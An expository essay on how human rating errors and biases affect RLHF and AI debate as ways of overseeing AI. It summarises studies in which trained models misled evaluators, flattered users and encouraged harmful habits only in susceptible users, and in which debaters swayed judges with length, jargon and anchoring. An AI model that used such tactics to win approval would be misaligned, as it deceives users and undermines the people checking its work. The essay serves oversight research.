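Suppose people rate a large number of answers. The quality of the answers and the errors in the ratings both follow bell curves with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the errors have nothing to do with quality. Over the whole set the errors cancel out, so the average rating is accurate. But the answer with the highest rating usually owes its place partly to its quality and partly to a generous mistake. Its expected quality is

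rating × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

which here is half its rating. The last column of the table shows the quality of the answer that a rater who made no errors would have picked.

| Answers rated | Rating of the winner | Its true quality | Quality with an accurate rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
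| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

With 1,000 answers, a developer who took the ratings at face value would expect the top-rated answer to have a quality of 4.6, but its actual quality would be 2.3. An analysis that assumed an accurate rater would also be too optimistic, with a prediction of 3.2. Despite the random errors, the top-rated answer improves as the number of answers grows, and averaging the ratings of ten independent people would raise its quality from 2.3 to 3.1.

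This depends on large errors being extremely rare, as they are under a bell curve. Suppose one answer in 1,000 hits a blind spot that adds 10 to its rating, whatever its quality. In a fixed set of answers, this raises the average rating by only 0.01. But the best-rated of 1,000 answers now has an average quality of about 1.0, lower than the 1.6 or so for the best-rated of 100. Among 10,000 answers, about ten hit the blind spot, and one of them almost certainly gets the highest rating. Its quality averages about 1.1, compared with 2.7 without the blind spot. Adding raters doesn't help if they all share the blind spot.

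A bias towards something the AI can add at will is even worse, because the AI can exploit it without relying on chance. Suppose each compliment to the user raises an answer's rating by 0.5 and lowers its worth by 0.2, perhaps by crowding out a criticism. In a data set where no answer contains more than one compliment, the bias changes ratings by at most 0.5. But adding ten compliments to the best of the 1,000 answers would raise its rating from 4.6 to 9.6 and lower its worth from 2.3 to 0.3. Adding twenty would raise its rating to 14.6 and lower its worth to −1.7, which is worse than picking an answer at random.

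The model eventually stops adding praise, because readers tire of it and RLHF usually penalizes a model for moving too far from its starting point. But neither limit depends on how much harm the praise does.

### Evaluators who accepted more wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how such training affects real evaluators. They trained language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then paid people to judge each answer within three minutes or each program within ten. After RLHF, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the output, although it was hardly more often correct. They accepted 48% of wrong programs, up from 30%. In one version of the reading task, they accepted 65% of wrong answers, up from 41%, and their overall error rate reached 58.5%, worse than guessing. They spent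 at least as long on the work as before, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the change.

Two years later, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reported serious flaws in the experiment's code. During training, the code cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions had no answer in the text given to the model. The reward models didn't receive the passages at all, so they could reward an argument only for sounding convincing. Chandna and colleagues corrected one of the three set-ups, using a newer model and the full passages. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They found no sign that the model was earning reward at the expense of accuracy, but they didn't repeat the human evaluations.

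Wen and colleagues also trained models using correctness itself as the reward. Those models did become more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the harm, but both the missing passages and human weakness contributed to that flaw.

The two sets of results are consistent if training reinforces whichever way of winning approval is easier. A model can win approval by giving the right answer when it can find it, but otherwise it can gain more approval only by becoming more convincing. The danger is therefore greatest on tasks at the limit of an AI's ability, which are often the hardest for evaluators to check.

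### Users who are easy to please

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback can reward misleading people. They say it has already happened in commercial systems, through feedback from users rather than paid annotators. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively flattering. The company said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the reward that had been limiting flattery.

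User feedback can also teach a model to treat some users differently from others. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users described a harmful habit, and some rewarded the model for encouraging it. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognize them from what they revealed about themselves. It encouraged the habit in those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

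A bias that affects 2% of the votes on a single answer can't overturn a clear majority, but it can do a great deal of harm if the AI can give different people different answers. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible to harmful encouragement, which earns +1 from them and −1 from everyone else, while good advice earns the reverse. An AI that treats everybody alike does best by giving good advice, which earns 0.96 on average. An AI that can tell the two groups apart earns 1 by giving each group what it rewards. An AI with only a clue about which group someone belongs to gains by acting on it only if the clue is more than 49 times as common among susceptible users as among everyone else. So the rarity of the bias offers some protection, but only if susceptible users are hard to identify.

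Paid annotators are harder to exploit in this way because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer. It can only learn what works on annotators in general, such as length or a confident tone, which inattentive people may judge by.

Williams and colleagues also found that these problems are hard to detect. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original on standard tests for flattery and toxicity. Using another AI to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in one setting the model stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to talk users out of booking instead. The users in the experiment were simulated, so it shows what training can do with such feedback but not how many real people would give it.

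### Mistakes that make people harder to persuade

Human error doesn't always give an approval-seeking AI more to exploit, though all these examples suggest it does. In 2022, the economists Geoffroy de Clippel and Xu Zhang studied a persuader who chooses what information to reveal to someone who doesn't update her beliefs by Bayes' rule. They showed that she may be easier or harder to persuade than a rational person, depending on her error.

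Suppose 30 of every 100 plans are good. A good plan is worth +1 to a person and a bad one −1, so she approves a plan only if she is at least 50% confident that it is good. The AI knows which plans are good, but it is rewarded for every plan she approves. She knows how often it recommends bad plans, so it will recommend all the good plans and as many bad ones as it can while keeping at least half of its recommendations good.

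| How far her beliefs move | Share of recommended plans that must be good | Plans approved, out of 100 | Total value to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter as far as they should | She never approves | 0 | 0 |
| Half as far as they should | 70% | 43 | +17 |
| As far as they should | 50% | 60 | 0 |
| One and a half times as far | 43% | 69 | −9 |

If the person is rational, the AI can recommend 30 bad plans along with the 30 good ones. Her confidence that a recommended plan is good is then exactly 50%, and she gains nothing from the AI's advice. Someone whose beliefs move only half as far as they should needs stronger evidence before she approves a plan, so the AI has to be more selective. It recommends only about 13 bad plans, and she ends up better off than the rational person. Assuming that she is rational would therefore be too pessimistic.

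Overreacting has the opposite effect, as does forgetting that the AI benefits from her approval. If she believed every recommendation, the AI would recommend all 100 plans and she would lose 40.

Caution can also lead people to reject good plans when the AI is honest. If the AI recommended only good plans, the rational person and the person whose confidence moves half as far would both approve all 30. The person whose confidence moves a quarter as far would reach only 47.5% confidence and reject them all.

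### What debate needs from its judge

If people can't reliably judge an AI's answers on their own, a second AI might help them by pointing out the first one's mistakes. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this method, called debate, in 2018, hoping that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a judge who couldn't have found the answer herself may still recognize the better argument.

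A year later, Irving and Amanda Askell argued that this hope depends on facts about people that computer scientists can't settle by theory. Judges have limited knowledge and many biases, and a debater trained to win might learn to exploit these weaknesses. So they called on social scientists to test how well people judge debates.

In their debate safety case, Buhl and colleagues state the assumption of "good human input" more narrowly. They expect random errors to average out during training, so only systematic errors matter, such as those a debater causes by playing on the judge's emotions. The developer must show that these errors are small. Training would mostly use an AI that imitates human judges, so the developer must also show that the imitation doesn't add systematic errors. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the most challenging parts of the case, and say it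 isn't clear how small the errors have to be.

Whether random errors average out depends on the method. When each of 1,000 answers is rated only once, the best-rated answer is partly lucky. A debater uses similar tactics in thousands of debates, so the judge's random errors average out. Suppose the honest side always has the better case, but the judge reverses 20% of her verdicts at random. Honesty then wins 80% of debates instead of 100%, and is still the best policy. But if some dishonest tactic makes her choose wrongly more than half the time, training will favour that tactic, and more debates will reinforce it.

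### Debaters who play on biases

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) measured how much such tactics can influence verdicts. They had AI models debate who was guilty in four detective stories with known solutions. In most debates, one side's arguments were designed to exploit a bias through unusual length, needless jargon, logical fallacies or an attempt to anchor the judge on early information. Each of 369 people judged one debate and could earn a bonus for naming the real culprit.

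These styles moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether that side was right or wrong. All four seemed to help, but there were too few judges to confirm the effect of any single style. Only 30% of judges correctly identified the side using the style. These judges chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges.

The 8.6-point figure may be too high for ordinary debates, because the researchers kept only debates in which the style had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge. But it may be too low for debaters trained to win, since nobody had trained these debaters against human judges. The two sides also never used such a style at the same time. If each side gains 8.6 points by using it, training will teach both to use it. The effects might then cancel out, leaving the honest side with the same advantage as before, or the rhetoric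 might make the evidence harder to follow.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. The order was fixed for each story, so these figures compare two stories with two others. The gap may mean that the first two stories were easier to solve, rather than that the bias is much larger.

### Judges who already lean towards the AI

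A judge may also favour one side before hearing any arguments. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. Confirmation bias is the more general tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. An annotator who sees an AI's answer first may have both biases, in addition to any anchoring.

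In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked 192 people four difficult questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants could question a language model that they knew was usually but not always right. It had answered three of each person's four questions correctly. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, much like a short debate.

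People were right 55% of the time before they consulted the model and 71% afterwards, but the model alone was right 75% of the time. Reading both sides made no significant difference overall. It did make people more accurate when the model was wrong, although the researchers hadn't planned that comparison.

In a second study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 similar questions. They saw the model's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half also received a list of points to check, written by the model. Those with the list were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. After their research, people in both groups were more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. Offering some of them a $15 bonus for each correct answer didn't prevent this. They may have become more confident whenever they confirmed any part of the model's reasoning.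 Ten other people who did the research without seeing an AI's answer were right 73% of the time, so the model's help made little difference to accuracy.

These results are discouraging if the aim is to answer more questions correctly, but they don't show that such judges would be useless for training. Suppose an AI is right 75% of the time, and a judge rejects 40% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones. Her verdicts are correct only 70% of the time, and she would raise that to 75% by approving every answer. But training on her verdicts would still reward the AI for being right, because she approves 80% of its right answers and only 60% of its wrong ones. If she approved everything, training would reward right and wrong answers equally.

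For the same reason, help that improves judgement only when the AI is wrong may be valuable even if it barely changes overall accuracy. As AI improves, it also gets harder for a judge to be more accurate than she would be by always agreeing with it. She has to reject wrong answers at more than three times the rate she rejects right ones if the AI is right 75% of the time, and at more than 19 times the rate if it is right 95% of the time.

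### A study in which debate helped

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found a more encouraging result. They chose ten topics in science and technology that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half the judges began with a false general belief about their topic. Each judge picked one of two more specific statements, read a debate about them between two copies of a strong language model, and then chose again.

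Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When they instead questioned a single AI adviser, who argued for the wrong statement half the time, their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change.

Confusion could explain part of the gain from debate, because the judges started below the 50% they would have scored by guessing. A debate that left everybody guessing would have raised their accuracy to about 50%. The percentages imply that about 90 people judged these debates, so 57.6% isn't clearly better than chance. But a separate set of judges, who read debates before discussing them in groups, improved from 52.0% to 63.0%. Together, the two results make it more likely that debate helped people find the truth.

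Combining independent judgements helped too. When Carro and colleagues grouped the judges and gave more weight to the more confident ones, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy further.

### Why the results differ

The improvement in Recchia and colleagues' first study, from 55% to 71%, is about as large as the improvement from debate in Carro and colleagues' study. Their conclusions differ mainly because they used different baselines. Carro and colleagues compared people's answers after the debate with their answers before it. They also compared debate with advice from an adviser who was right only half the time, so nobody could have beaten chance by trusting that adviser. Recchia and colleagues compared people with a model that was right 75% of the time, so anyone who trusted it completely would have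 beaten the average participant.

The judges also differed in whether they could learn the AI's own answer. In debate experiments, they usually don't know which answer the AI would give if asked directly, so they can't defer to it. Recchia and colleagues' participants knew the model's answer or could ask for it. The researchers argue that evaluators outside the laboratory will often be in the same position, since someone checking a powerful AI is likely to know or guess what it would say. If so, debate experiments that hide the AI's answer will give too optimistic a picture.

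Debate may also help only when the critic knows something useful and the judge checks it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used AI judges on programming and logic problems with known answers. Adding a critic improved the judges' verdicts in three of five pairings of models, where the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge treated its objections as claims to verify. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the objections without checking them. One round of criticism gave almost all the benefit.

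A similar pattern may hold for people. In the detective stories, judges who cited physical evidence for their verdicts were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Liu and colleagues note that this doesn't show that pointing people to such evidence would make them more accurate.

None of these human studies trained the debaters on their judges' verdicts, so they can't show what happens when training rewards debaters for their judges' mistakes. Experiments that do train debaters on verdicts have used AI judges. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a 2026 paper, describes one in which the judge was instructed to ignore persuasive language. According to Carro and colleagues, it provided the first evidence that debate training makes models less likely to earn rewards without doing the task properly, compared with ordinary training on AI feedback. But they also cite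 an experiment in which debate training raised accuracy in mathematics while the debaters learned to exploit their judge.

### Allowing for slips in advance

Another approach is to ask less of the judge. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) describe a procedure in which a person makes a series of small checks on an AI's claim, rather than deciding whether a whole argument is convincing. For example, she might check whether one randomly chosen speaker in a conference schedule has a conflict. She rejects the claim if any check fails and accepts it once enough have passed.

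The procedure allows for her mistakes. Suppose each check, done perfectly, would miss a false claim at most half the time, but she misreads a fixed share of the results. The table shows what happens if the AI supplies whatever she needs for each check.

| Number of checks | False claims accepted, 2% slips | True claims accepted, 2% slips | False claims accepted, 10% slips | True claims accepted, 10% slips |
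|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 98% | 55% | 90% |
| 5 | 3.5% | 90% | 5.0% | 59% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 82% | 0.3% | 35% |

The figures for false claims are upper limits. If the checker is assumed to be perfect, more checks are always better, because each one catches more false claims and none rejects a true one. But real people make mistakes, so each extra check is another chance to reject a true claim. Someone who makes mistakes 2% of the time can keep false acceptances below 5% and still accept 90% of true claims by making five checks. Someone who makes mistakes 10% of the time can't meet both targets with any number of checks.

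Splitting a difficult check into simpler ones can help. Zhang and colleagues show that, under some conditions, several simple checks can meet both targets when one difficult check requiring the same total effort can't. But splitting helps only if each check becomes easy enough to make up for the additional chances of error.

The limit on false claims holds whatever the AI says, a much stronger guarantee than an experiment with one set of debaters can support. But it depends on knowing how often each check misses a false claim and how often the person makes a mistake. Zhang and colleagues assume these rates are known, and their simulations used AI models in place of people. The limit fails if an AI can word its replies so that people err more often than the developer allowed for. The procedure also applies only to claims that are definitely true or false, so it could help someone check a schedule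 but not decide which of two honest answers is kinder.
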